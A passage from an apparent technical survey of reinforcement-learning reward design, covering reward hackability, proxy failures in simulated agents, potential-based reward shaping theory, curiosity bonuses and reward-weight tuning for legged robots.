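| Policy at γ = 0.99 | Shaped return | Task return |
| --- | --- | --- |
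| Walk to the goal | 103.0 | 94.1 |
| Walk to the last state and pace there | 53.7 | −100 |
| Pace at the start, but head for the goal one time in 1,000 | 53.3 | −90.7 |

Both rewards rank walking to the goal first, but they rank the last two policies in opposite orders. The test from *Correlated Proxies* instead compares the result with a base policy. If the base policy walks to the goal, the corridor's reward passes at 0.99 but fails at 0.999. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition less strict than the one from Skalse and colleagues.

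Skalse and colleagues proved that almost every proxy is hackable once agents may act at random. The reason is easiest to see for agents that can flip a coin at the start and remember the result. Suppose the true reward and the proxy agree on the best policy and the worst. If an agent follows the best policy with probability λ and the worst otherwise, its return rises steadily with λ under both rewards. Any other policy has the same return as this mixture at some λ = α under the true reward and at some λ = β under the proxy. If α and β differ, the mixture with λ halfway between them does better than that policy under one reward and worse under the other, so the pair is hackable. An unhackable pair must therefore have α = β for every policy, which means both rewards rank all policies identically. A separate proof covers agents that can't remember the coin flip.

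The problem remains even if we consider only policies that score close to the best on the proxy, or only policies that almost always choose the same action in a given state. Simplified rewards can be safe if the set of possible policies is finite. Suppose the cleaning robot's three rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner, the robot never chooses at random, and the proxy gives 1 for each room. The proxy is then unhackable, because any two rooms are worth more than any one. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the proxy gives a higher score to cleaning the attic and bedroom than to cleaning the kitchen alone, although the attic and bedroom together are worth only 2.5 to the owner.

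Skalse and colleagues stress that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". One reason is that their definition treats both directions of disagreement between the proxy and the true reward alike. A dishwashing agent could solve climate change and earn no reward for it, but there is no need to worry that training it to clean dishes will lead it to that policy. Researchers have to run experiments to estimate the actual risk.

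### Sudden failures in more capable agents

Pan and colleagues ran the first systematic experiments of this kind, using nine deliberately flawed rewards in four simulated environments. They sorted the flaws into three types. A misweighted reward includes the right quantities but gives them the wrong relative importance. A reward with an ontological error uses a different quantity to capture the same idea, such as average speed in place of commuting time. A reward with a scope error covers too small an area. For example, a city that monitors speeds only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets.

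For each reward, the researchers trained neural networks of different sizes, the largest 100 to 10,000 times as big as the smallest.

| Environment | Flaw in the reward | Type | Did the true reward fall as networks grew? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | Misweighting | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for lane changes | Misweighting | Yes, suddenly |
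| Traffic | Average speed replaces commuting time | Ontological | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Speed counts only near the merge | Scope | Yes, suddenly |
| COVID policy | Too small a penalty for harm to health | Misweighting | No |
| COVID policy | No political cost | Ontological | Yes, suddenly |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Misweighting | No |
| Riverraid | Survival without shooting replaces game score | Ontological | No |
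| Insulin dosing | Health risk replaces cost of treatment | Ontological | Yes, gradually |

The speed reward shows how a sudden failure can happen. When the agent controlled a car that had to merge onto a highway, smaller networks merged and slowed the other traffic slightly, while larger ones stopped the car on the ramp. Suppose 19 cars are on the highway at 30 metres per second, and merging slows everyone, including the merging car, to 27. The average speed is 27 if the car merges and 28.5 if it stays still on the ramp. But the passengers on the ramp never arrive, so the average commuting time rises sharply. Waiting on the ramp is a different behaviour from merging, so a designer couldn't have predicted the failure by extending the trend from the smaller networks.

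Increasing an agent's abilities in other ways had similar effects. When the traffic agent could control its acceleration more finely, its proxy reward stayed about the same and its true reward fell. The Riverraid reward with too little weight on smooth movement was harmless as networks grew, but with longer training the agent's true reward rose and then fell. Greater ability helped in one case, where larger networks rewarded for survival without shooting flew more skilfully and raised their game score by passing checkpoints.

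The count of five failures in nine depends on what the researchers chose as the true reward. In the insulin task, larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure for a patient who wants the cheapest treatment, assuming an emergency visit costs $1,350 and a unit of insulin costs $0.32. Many doctors would call the "proxy" the better objective. In the COVID task, agents with larger networks kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low by imposing restrictions early, which counts as a failure only because early restrictions may be unpopular. The traffic cases are much more convincing, since almost nobody would want the car to stay on the ramp.

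Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies without access to the true reward. Their detectors compared a policy's actions with those of a trusted policy, usually from a smaller network. One detector rated a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one 89% of the time in a highway bottleneck task, but only 45% of the time in the COVID task, below the 50% expected from guessing. Every detector did poorly on at least one task.

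### Why correlation with the true reward is not enough

To test whether these failures happened simply because the proxies were bad, Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between proxy and true rewards over 30 runs. They did this once with agents from very early in training and once with trained agents. The correlation was positive in three of the four environments they examined, including cases with reward hacking, and lower for the trained agents than for the early ones. It was negative only for average speed at the merge.

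The later paper *Correlated Proxies* explains why a high correlation offers so little protection. It defines a proxy by its correlation with the true reward on the states and actions that a base policy visits, so the two rewards can differ arbitrarily everywhere else. The corridor is an extreme example. If the base policy always walks to the goal, the task rewards are −1, −1, −1 and 100, and the shaped rewards are 2, 2, 2 and 100, so the correlation is exactly 1. At γ = 0.999 the best policy for the shaped reward still paces forever, because it makes backward moves that the base policy never makes.

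*Correlated Proxies* therefore penalises an agent for visiting states and actions at different rates from the base policy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead train the agent against the worst reward function that would still have the assumed correlation r with the proxy. They prove that the gain in true reward over the base policy is at least

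r·m − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − m²),

where m is the gain in proxy reward and χ² measures how far the agent's visits differ from the base policy's. The gains are averages per step in units of the standard deviation under the base policy. With r = 0.8 and m = 1, the guaranteed gain is 0.2 if χ² is 2. If χ² is 5, the bound falls to −0.4, so the same improvement on the proxy could come with a loss on the true reward.

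In tests on five environments, this method had better worst-case returns than the penalty from *Correlated Proxies*, and its average returns were higher and varied less across a wide range of correlations. Both methods need a reasonable base policy, and the bound covers only agents that, in each state, take only actions the base policy would sometimes take there. A designer who adds shaping rewards because no agent can yet do the task may have no such policy. Language-model training usually has one, the model before reinforcement learning, but reward hacking has become a major concern there too.

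## Shaping rewards that leave the best behaviour unchanged

Taking the bonus back for each move away from the goal stops the corridor agent from pacing, and Ng, Harada and Russell turned this repair into a general rule. The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), its potential, and adds the discounted change in potential to the reward for each step:

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

They proved that this addition leaves the set of best policies unchanged. The potential can be any bounded function, even a badly chosen one, as long as it stays fixed, F uses the same γ as the return, and terminal states have a potential of zero.

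### Two proofs

The shorter proof adds up the shaping rewards over a run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The agent gains γΦ(s₁) on arriving in s₁ and, after discounting, loses the same amount on leaving it. The potentials of later states cancel in the same way, so the discounted shaping rewards over T steps sum to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). The term γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero in an endless task, and it is zero at a terminal state with zero potential. Shaping therefore changes the return by −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does. Since the agent doesn't choose its starting state, the ranking of policies stays the same. In the terms of the first section, the shaped reward is an unhackable proxy for the task reward.

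The other proof uses the Bellman equation. The best action values satisfy Q\*(s, a) = E[r + γ max Q\*(s′, a′)], where the maximum is over the next action a′. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, and adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) on the right, gives

Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q\*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′)) ].

This is the Bellman equation for the shaped reward, and Q\* − Φ solves it. For γ below 1 it has only one bounded solution, so the optimal action values under the shaped reward are Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s). Shaping subtracts the same Φ(s) from the value of every action in a state, so the best action does not change.

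Klassen points out that the same identity holds for the values of any policy. A policy that is nearly optimal for the shaped reward is therefore equally close to optimal for the task reward. This matters because training rarely finds the exact optimum.

### The corridor repaired

In the corridor, each of the first three moves to the right gives a reward of −1, and the last one, into the goal, gives 100. Suppose the four states have potentials of −9, −6, −3 and 0, and the goal has a potential of 0. Without discounting, the shaped reward is 2 for a move forward between two of the four states and −4 for a move back. Moving forward and then back gives a total of −2, the same as under the task reward, whereas the fixed bonus gave +1.

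At γ = 0.999, where the fixed bonus caused the agent to pace forever, the returns are:

| Policy | Task reward alone | With a fixed bonus of 3 | With the potential |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walk to the goal | 96.7 | 105.7 | 105.7 |
| Pace at the start | −1,000 | 500.8 | −991 |
| Walk to the last state and pace there | −1,000 | about 504 | −991 |

The starting state has a potential of −9, so the potential raises every return by 9. The agent still earns extra reward for its first steps towards the goal, but it can't earn that reward again by going back and repeating them.

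### Where episodes end

The cancellation works only if the agent leaves every state it enters. It never leaves a terminal state, so it would keep any potential it received on arrival. For example, suppose an agent chooses between two exits at γ = 0.99. Exit A gives a reward of 1 and exit B gives 0. The starting state and exit A have a potential of 0, but the designer has mistakenly given exit B a potential of 2. Exit B then returns 0.99 × 2 = 1.98 and exit A returns 1, so the agent learns to take the worse exit. Setting B's potential to zero restores the returns to 1 and 0.

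Grześ analysed this problem in 2017. Bahrpeyma adds that when an algorithm learns the potential, the engineer has to impose the zero explicitly, because the learning process does not guarantee it.

*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) also requires a zero potential when a time limit cuts an episode off. This is right if the code treats the cut-off as a real ending. But if the code uses the corrected target r + γV(s′) from the section on setting the discount factor, the learner treats the episode as continuing, so s′ should keep its ordinary potential.

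### Potentials that change during training

Devlin and Kudenko extended the theorem in 2012 to potentials that change from step to step. The shaping reward becomes

Fₖ = γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s),

where k counts the steps. The terms still cancel because the agent gains and loses each state's potential according to the same version of Φ. Suppose the agent enters a state with a potential of 5, and an update raises the state's potential to 8 before the agent leaves. The departure must still subtract 5. If the code subtracts 8, the agent loses 3 that it never received.

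This mistake is easy to make with a replay buffer. Bahrpeyma distinguishes two ways of updating old shaping rewards. Recomputing only the arrival term with the newest potential breaks the cancellation. Recomputing both terms gives a valid shaping reward, but each update slightly changes the problem the agent is solving, and the theorem doesn't cover learning across these changes.

He also limits the guarantee to potentials that depend only on things the state includes, such as the time. If a potential depends on the agent's own network, the theorem applies to an enlarged problem in which the network is part of the state, and it doesn't guarantee that the best policy for the original task stays the same.

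### What the converse rules out

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that any shaping reward without the potential form changes the best policy in at least one possible task. People sometimes misread this as saying that such a reward changes the best policy in every task. For someone who knows nothing about the transition probabilities or the task reward, the only safe choices are therefore potential-based shaping and multiplying all rewards by a positive number. Knowing them may make many other bonuses safe. For example, the corridor's fixed bonus doesn't have the potential form, but at γ = 0.99 the best policy was still to walk to the goal.

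The converse holds because, without the potential form, two routes from the same state to the same ending can collect different discounted totals of shaping reward. We can then construct a task that offers only these two routes and whose task reward is slightly higher on the one with the smaller shaping total. With shaping, the agent takes the other route.

*Reward Shaping*, a set of online notes, traces transformations that preserve the best policy back to work by Porteus in 1975. It calls the 1999 converse partial because the proof assumes "complete" transition dynamics, and it mentions a similar result under weaker assumptions.

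### Choosing a potential

Any potential preserves the best policy, but some help much more than others. The ideal one is V\*, the value of each state under the best policy. In the corridor without discounting, V\* is 97, 98, 99 and 100 for the four states. With these potentials and zero at the goal, each forward move earns 0 and each backward move earns −2, so the agent can identify the right move from its immediate reward.

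An agent with this potential doesn't need to look ahead. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier work in which Westenbroek and colleagues used this property to train directly on hardware with a discount factor of zero. The potential must still use the task's own γ so that it contains information about later rewards. Westenbroek and colleagues had to raise the discount factor when the value function was too inaccurate.

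Nobody knows V\* before training, so designers approximate it. Ng, Harada and Russell tested the idea in a square grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners. Each move succeeded with a probability of 0.8 and otherwise went in a random direction, and every step cost 1. They estimated that an attempt to move closer makes about 0.8 steps of progress, which gives

Φ(s) = −(distance to the goal)/0.8.

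A step closer then earns 1.25 − 1 = 0.25 and a step away earns −2.25. An attempt to move closer earns about zero on average, as expected if the potential is close to V\*. They also tried half this potential to see whether a poorer estimate would help.

In another grid, the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The potential depended on n, the number of subgoals the agent had reached, and t, an estimate of how many steps the task takes:

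Φ(s) = −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5.

With t = 40, for example, the potential is −36 at the start and −28 after the first flag, so the agent earns 8 for each flag. It can't collect a flag twice, and the potential doesn't reward wandering between flags. Ng, Harada and Russell report that potentials based on distance and on subgoals can substantially reduce learning time.

### Shaping as a head start

For a learner that stores its action values in a table, potential-based shaping does the same thing as starting with better values. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003), proved this by comparing the updates. With shaping, Q-learning changes Q(s, a) in proportion to

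r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

Rearranging the terms gives

r + γ max [Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)],

which is the ordinary update for a learner without shaping whose values are Q + Φ. If one learner starts at zero and receives shaping rewards, and the other starts at Φ(s) for every action in s and receives none, they make identical updates. Their tables always differ by Φ(s). They also choose the same actions if they only compare the values of actions within a state, as when an agent usually takes the action with the highest value and occasionally picks one at random.

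Given this equivalence, a bad potential amounts to a wrong first guess, which only delays a learner of this kind because experience gradually overwrites it. An engineer using a table of values can also get the same effect more simply by writing Φ into the table before training and leaving the rewards unchanged.

This is much harder with a neural network, which has no separate entry for each state and changes its estimates for many states with every update. Bahrpeyma warns against assuming that the equivalence holds for such networks, or for agents whose choices depend on the absolute level of the values. The equivalence also fails when the potential changes, even though shaping with a changing potential preserves the best policy.

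### Rewards for standing still

With discounting, an agent that stands still receives a shaping reward of γΦ(s) − Φ(s) = −(1 − γ)Φ(s) per step, which grows in size as the potential moves away from zero. At γ = 0.99, a constant potential of −100 gives the agent +1 at every step for doing nothing, and a constant potential of +100 gives it −1.

These shaping rewards add the same discounted total to every run, however the agent behaves. With the potential of −100, standing still forever earns a discounted total of 100. An agent that ends the episode loses the later shaping rewards, but its last step earns 0 − (−100) = 100, exactly what those rewards would have been worth. In the section on task rewards, a plain reward of +1 per step caused an agent to wait beside the goal unless the goal was worth more than 100. The potential avoids this because the 100 on the last step makes up for the rewards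 the agent loses by finishing.

A beginner doesn't know about the payment at the end. Suppose the potential is minus the distance to the goal and the agent is 100 steps away. Its shaping reward is:

| Move | Potential −distance | Potential 100 − distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One step closer | 1.99 | 0.99 |
| Standing still | 1 | 0 |
| One step away | 0.01 | −0.99 |

With the first potential, even moving away earns a positive reward. An agent whose values start at zero may then repeat whichever move it tried first, because the untried moves are still valued at zero. Adding 100 to the potentials gives the rewards for these moves sensible signs, but the last step into the goal then earns a shaping reward of −99. Unless the goal reward is larger than 99, the agent will at first rate finishing as a bad move.

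Müller and Kudenko work out when the first impression is right. If all action values start at Q₀, the first update raises an action's value only if its shaped reward exceeds (1 − γ)Q₀. Their remedy is to add b/(γ − 1) to the potential of every non-terminal state, which adds b to the reward for every step that doesn't end the episode. They choose

b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r,

where r is the usual task reward per step. For r = −1, Q₀ = 0 and γ = 0.95, b is 1 and the shift is −20. The shift cancels the step penalty, so that the sign of a reward depends only on the original potential.

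In a grid task with a reward only at the goal, the agent found the best policy within 250,000 steps only when the shift b matched the starting values. The potential was based on the exact distance to the goal, so a mismatch was enough to make the agent fail even with an accurate potential. With a penalty of 1 per step, again only the matching shift worked, and not in every run. The shift gave the agent a large reward whenever the time limit ended an episode, and in some runs the agent kept returning to the place where that had happened.

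Müller and Kudenko also tested the shift on two classic control tasks with neural networks. In the pole-balancing task, where each step earns +1, the networks learned faster than without shaping when b was zero or negative, and learned almost nothing when b was positive. In the other task, a car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, each step costs 1, and the potential rewarded speed. Only b = 0 and b = 1 solved it reliably, and b = 1, which cancels the step penalty, gave the best policies. These results suggest that the theorem is a poor guide to how a network learns, since in theory a constant shift changes only the starting return.

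### Easier tuning for a running robot

Most robotics teams reward a desirable quantity directly, for example by giving a reward at every step for keeping the body upright. Jeon and colleagues compared these direct rewards with potentials built from the same quantities. They trained a simulated version of the MIT Humanoid to run at commanded speeds, controlling ten leg joints 100 times a second. The baseline reward covered the commanded motion, smoothness and the limits of the motors. The shaping terms covered an upright body, a body height of 0.6 metres and the position of the leg joints.

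The potentials made learning only slightly faster, and all three versions reached similar performance. Results varied less across the ten runs when the potentials were used, with a variance of 0.95, compared with 1.91 for the direct rewards and 2.03 for the baseline alone.

Direct rewards and potentials differed most clearly when the researchers varied the weight of each shaping term from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. With direct rewards, the robot performed worse on the baseline reward when the weights were high. The reward for an upright body lowered performance most, because a runner's torso naturally leans and sways. With potentials, performance changed much less. Even at the tuned weights, the robot with direct rewards ran at an average height of 0.596 metres, almost exactly the target, while the robot with potentials settled at 0.639 metres.

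Jeon and colleagues found training unstable with the correct formula, so they set γ to 1 inside the shaping term and kept 0.99 elsewhere. This removes the payment for standing still but also the guarantee. The cost is easy to calculate, since

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′).

The agent receives a correct shaping reward plus a direct reward of 1% of the potential. The upright term has a maximum of 1 and a weight of 1, so the extra reward is at most 0.01 per step, compared with up to 10 for running at the commanded speed. At ten times the weight, it is at most 0.1. The direct version of the same term starts with a weight of 5, so at ten times the weight it gives up to 50 per step, which outweighs the reward for running. This probably explains most of the difference in tolerance, and it suggests that breaking the rule did little harm here. The extra reward would matter more with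 a larger potential or a lower γ.

The robots trained on the baseline alone ran with their legs turned inwards, which probably helped them avoid falls early in training and later made fast turns difficult. Both kinds of shaping corrected this gait. A correct potential can affect which gait the robots learn even though, by the theorem, it doesn't change which gait is best.

### When shaping speeds up learning

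The theorem doesn't guarantee that learning will be faster or that the task reward is well chosen. In the boat-racing game, adding a potential to the score would have left circling in the lagoon just as rewarding.

*The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning* (Laud and DeJong, 2003) explains the benefit of shaping through the reward horizon, the number of decisions an agent must look ahead before rewards reliably show which action is best. The reward horizon depends on when informative rewards arrive, unlike the effective horizon, which depends on γ. If the agent can win only at the end of a long task, the reward horizon may be the whole task, but shaping with a perfect potential reduces it to one step in a predictable environment.

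They designed a simple algorithm that tries every plan within the reward horizon. With four actions and predictable moves, there are 4 plans for a horizon of one, 1,024 for a horizon of five and about a million for a horizon of ten, so the experience the algorithm needs grows exponentially with the horizon. For a fixed horizon, the experience needed depends on the number of states that a good policy visits rather than the number in the whole environment. Good shaping can therefore save the agent from exploring states it will never need.

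Laud and DeJong tested whether this applies to ordinary Q-learning by training a simulated two-legged walker in episodes of about 30 actions. They took a shaping reward that already worked well and delayed it by giving its average at longer intervals.

| Shaping reward | Episodes until the average distance reached 11 metres |
| --- | --- |
| After every action | 1,400 |
| After every 5 actions | 2,700 |
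| After every 15 actions | 4,500 |
| None | 7,000 |

Each figure is an average of ten runs. The experiment isolates the effect of delay because the content of the advice stays the same. It doesn't help a designer who isn't sure whether the advice is good.

In 2022, Gupta and colleagues instead combined shaping with a method that explores by seeking unfamiliar states, and proved that some choices of shaping reduce the experience needed (summarised by Bahrpeyma). Both results apply only to particular algorithms. For the neural networks that most engineers use, the only way to find out whether a potential helps is to train with and without it and compare the task reward.

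### Turning arbitrary advice into a potential

Many useful hints are hard to express as a score for each state. An expert may simply want to say "go right or down here". Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to convert such advice in 2015. Their method learns a potential Φ(s, a) for each state and action, using the negative of the expert's reward, so that in the end

Φ(s, a) = −R_expert + γΦ(s′, a′).

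The resulting shaping reward, γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), equals R_expert, so the agent receives the expert's reward unchanged. Yet the method was supposed to preserve the best policy whatever reward the expert gave.

In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) found an error in Harutyunyan and colleagues' method. When a potential depends on the action, shaping lowers each action's value by a different amount, so the agent has to add the potential back before comparing actions. Harutyunyan and colleagues added back only the initial potential, which was zero, when they should have added back the current one.

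The problem appeared even in a grid of four cells, where the goal was worth 1, γ was 0.3, and a bad expert gave 1 for every move away from the goal. An agent next to the goal can step away and back forever and earn 1 + 0.09 + 0.0081 + …, or about 1.10, more than the goal is worth. Agents trained with the original method never learned the shortest route, even with more exploration. Agents trained with the corrected method learned it, but when the expert gave good advice, they learned more slowly than agents given no advice. The potential of an advised action keeps falling during training, so adding back the latest value subtracts more than the agent has gained from shaping so far, which discourages the action the expert recommended.

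Behboudian and colleagues instead leave the reward alone and use the advice only to choose actions. The agent learns one set of action values from the task reward and another from the advice, and picks the action with the highest sum. The weight on the advice falls steadily from 1 to 0, after which the agent acts on the task values alone. With good advice, the agent learned faster in a larger grid and in pole balancing, and it recovered from bad advice in the small grid. However, the researchers chose how fast the weight fell based on the quality of the advice, using 5 episodes for the bad expert and 50 for the good one, and a designer who doesn't know whether the advice is good has to guess how fast to lower the weight.

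### Curiosity bonuses

When nobody can give useful advice, designers often reward the agent for reaching unfamiliar states. One popular method, random network distillation, trains a network to predict the output of another network with fixed random weights. The trained network's error is large for states it has rarely been trained on, and the agent receives this error as a bonus.

Such bonuses can change the best policy. A screen showing random noise stays unpredictable, so some curious agents keep watching it instead of doing the task. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards, agents trained with random network distillation tend to seek danger, which researchers call "dancing with skulls".

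One way to keep curiosity bonuses from changing the best behaviour is to subtract them all at the end of the episode. Because later rewards are discounted, the deduction must grow with the delay to cancel the bonuses, so it becomes very large in a long episode. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that agents trained this way never scored a point in Montezuma's Revenge. Subtracting each bonus after a fixed delay worked best with a delay of one step, but still did worse than leaving the bonus uncorrected.

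They also adapted the method from Behboudian and colleagues by reducing the curiosity bonus to zero halfway through training. The agents did well at first, but their scores fell as the bonus disappeared and never recovered. In theory, removing the bonus lets an agent settle on the best policy, but the agents apparently still needed it to keep finding rewards in a game this hard.

The new method from Forbes and colleagues corrects the bonus one action at a time. It estimates the future task reward and the future curiosity reward separately, and adjusts the bonus only when curiosity would change which actions look better than the current policy's average. For example, suppose an action is worth 4 on the task in a state where the policy averages 5. If curiosity adds 4 for this action but only 2 on average, the combined values are 8 and 7, so the action wrongly looks better than average. The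 method lowers the bonus by slightly more than 1, which brings the action's combined value just below 7. If an action is at least as good as average on the task but curiosity would make it look worse, the method raises the bonus.

Although this shaping reward doesn't have the potential form, it is consistent with the converse because the correction uses value estimates from the task itself. All the versions that Forbes and colleagues tested scored higher than uncorrected curiosity in Montezuma's Revenge. The best version, which introduced the correction gradually as the estimates improved, beat it by a statistically significant margin over 20 runs.

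The proof assumes that value estimates are accurate and that the learning algorithm never settles on a policy that changing one action would clearly improve. In a game with rare rewards, the agent's estimates are poor for much of its training, which makes the method least reliable during the period when exploration matters most. Results from one difficult game are also limited evidence that the method works in general.

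### Potentials from a vision-language model

A potential can also be learned from a model that interprets images, rather than written by hand. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, give a vision-language model a short description of the goal and ask which of two images from training shows more progress. They train a network to score the preferred images higher and use its output, scaled to between 0 and 0.9, as the potential. Reaching the goal earns 1, so shaping cannot make the reward for success negative.

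The models were small enough to run on a single graphics processor, and their labels were often wrong. In simulated tasks with a robot arm, the labels were correct 75% of the time for opening a microwave, 59% for pressing a button and 48% for opening a drawer, which is no better than guessing. For four of the seven tasks, the model chose the second image at least 80% of the time, even though each pair appeared in both orders.

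Agents with the learned potential still did better than agents rewarded only for success, though only slightly where the labels were no more accurate than chance. When the researchers instead added the network's score directly to the reward, the agents did about as well on two tasks but learned worse policies on three others, including pressing the button. On the button-pressing task, agents with the potential also did better than agents given a dense, hand-designed reward that used information unavailable to the agent.

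To test how much label accuracy matters, Müller and Kudenko replaced the model with an artificial labeller that made mistakes at a fixed rate. Agents learned a door-opening task faster when the labels were more accurate, based on 20 runs per setting. When every label was wrong, agents learned more slowly at first than those without shaping, but they still learned to open the door.

The theorem would imply these results if the potential were fixed, but it changes throughout training. The method recomputes all stored shaping rewards after each update, so by Bahrpeyma's analysis the agent solves a series of slightly different problems, and the theorem applies only to each one separately. The evidence that the whole process is safe therefore comes mainly from the experiments, particularly the runs in which every label was wrong.

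## Tuning the reward by trial and error, by people and by language models

Few designers get a reward right at the first attempt. They write one, train a policy on it, watch what the policy does, then change the reward and train again. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experienced practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward this way. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* mentions a joke name for the procedure, "graduate student descent", a play on gradient descent. Each round requires a full training run, so a person usually tries only a handful of rewards. Language models can now automate this process and try dozens of rewards.

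### A walking robot's reward, term by term

Rewards for walking robots are usually weighted sums, r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …, in which each term measures one quantity and the designer tunes the weights. Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026), in *Bridging the Gap*, list the terms for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot that learns to follow commanded speeds over rough ground:

| Term | Form | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
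| Matching the commanded horizontal speed | exp(−error²/0.25) | 1.0 |
| Matching the commanded turning speed | exp(−error²/0.25) | 0.5 |
| Time the feet spend in the air | a statistic of the gait | 0.125 |
| Vertical speed | square | −2.0 |
| Rolling and pitching | sum of squares | −0.05 |
| Joint torques | sum of squares | −0.00001 |
| Joint accelerations | sum of squares | −0.00000025 |
| Change in action since the last step | sum of squares | −0.01 |
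| Contacts by the wrong body parts | count | −1.0 |

Comparing the weights directly is misleading, because the terms have different units. The torque weight looks negligible, but if each of the twelve joints exerts 30 newton-metres, the squares add up to 10,800 and the penalty is 0.11 per step. The shape of a term matters too. The speed term is 1 at the commanded speed, 0.37 at an error of 0.5 metres per second and 0.02 at an error of 1, so a robot starting from rest gains the least from its first improvements. If the command is 1 metre per second, speeding up from 0 to 0.1 adds only 0.02, while speeding up from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.16.

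To see what one weight can do, suppose the command is to walk straight ahead at 1 metre per second. A walking robot gets within 0.1 of that speed, its squared torques add up to 12,000, and the remaining terms cost it 0.15. A standing robot needs squared torques of 4,000 to hold itself up and pays nothing else. Both match the turning command, which is zero. A robot that falls ends the episode and earns nothing more. With these made-up but plausible figures, the rewards per step are:

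| Torque weight | Walking | Standing still | After a fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.00001 (published) | 1.19 | 0.48 | 0 |
| −0.00012 | −0.13 | 0.04 | 0 |
| −0.0002 | −1.09 | −0.28 | 0 |

Walking is the best policy at the published weight. Standing still becomes better than walking when the weight is about ten times larger, and above about 0.00013 the best policy is to fall over at once. The value in the bottom row is the one Sabatini and colleagues use in the same paper for three smaller robots whose joints exert much less torque. Using that value for ANYmal could make it learn to fall over instead of walk. ANYmal's reward has no penalty for falling, but the paper's two humanoid robots have a penalty of 200, which at γ = 0.99 outweighs a loss of almost 2 per step forever.

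Khandelwal and Gupta (2026) report a similar case in *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research*. An AI agent, Anthropic's Claude, ran most of the tuning loop for another four-legged robot through more than 70 experiments, while a person set the broad direction. When the agent put weights of 10 on errors in body height and tilt and 0.1 on contact forces, every episode ended with the robot's body hitting the ground. The best reward it found kept both weights of 10, but made the contact penalty a tenth as large and raised the weights for following commands. With that reward, 97% of episodes ran to the time limit. Whether a weight is too large depends on the other weights, so changing one at a time can rule out a value that would work alongside different ones.

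A penalty that is too small causes the opposite problem. In *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025), a simulated four-legged robot trained only on its main reward tilted by more than 30 degrees, while a well-chosen fixed penalty kept the tilt below 10 degrees. The paper's method adjusts the reward weights during training, so nobody has to tune the penalty by hand.

Designers also reuse existing weights. *CARO* (2026) lists fourteen reward terms for a four-legged robot, and eight of them have the same weights as in the ANYmal table, so both teams probably started from shared code. *CARO* sets the weight for time in the air to 1.0 instead of 0.125.

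### Scale

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged, but it can change what a network learns. Larger rewards produce larger errors in the value network's predictions, which can have much the same effect as setting the learning rate too high.

Some algorithms also add a term that doesn't grow with the reward. Soft actor-critic, which Sabatini and colleagues adapt, maximises the reward plus α times the randomness of the policy, to encourage exploration. If α is fixed, multiplying the rewards by 10 has the same effect on the best policy as dividing α by 10, so the scale of the rewards can change which policy is best. Their version tunes α automatically to keep the randomness near a target, which should cancel most of this effect.

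Changing the weights also changes the scale of the total reward, so totals computed with different weights can't be compared. Khandelwal and Gupta report that late in their project, the agent raised the two weights for following commands from 7 and 3.5 to 8 and 4. The total reward rose from 153.4 to 174.1, but the error in the robot's speed got worse, from 0.263 to 0.282. Multiplying 153.4 by 8/7 gives 175.3, so the larger weights account for the entire rise. Using a measure in physical units, such as the speed error, avoids this problem, as does dividing each term by its weight.

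Reruns of the best configuration all gave an error of 0.263, which suggests that they shared a random seed. If so, they don't show how much the error would vary with a new seed, and the improvement from 0.266 to 0.263 that decided the final weights may be noise.

### What clipping hides

Clipping limits each reward to a chosen range so that one extreme value can't disrupt training. Researchers who trained early neural-network agents on Atari games clipped each reward to between −1 and 1. A target worth 10 points and one worth 500 then both earn the agent a reward of 1, so it has no reason to prefer the second.

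Another version sets the total to zero whenever the penalties exceed the rewards. *Learning a Vision-Based Footstep Planner for Hierarchical Walking Control* (2025) does this for a walking robot, because large penalties can destabilise learning. (The printed formula takes the minimum of the total and zero, which would keep only the negative totals, but the text makes clear that it should be the maximum.) In the bottom row of the torque table, this clipping would turn all three rewards into zero, which would remove the robot's incentive to fall without giving it one to walk.

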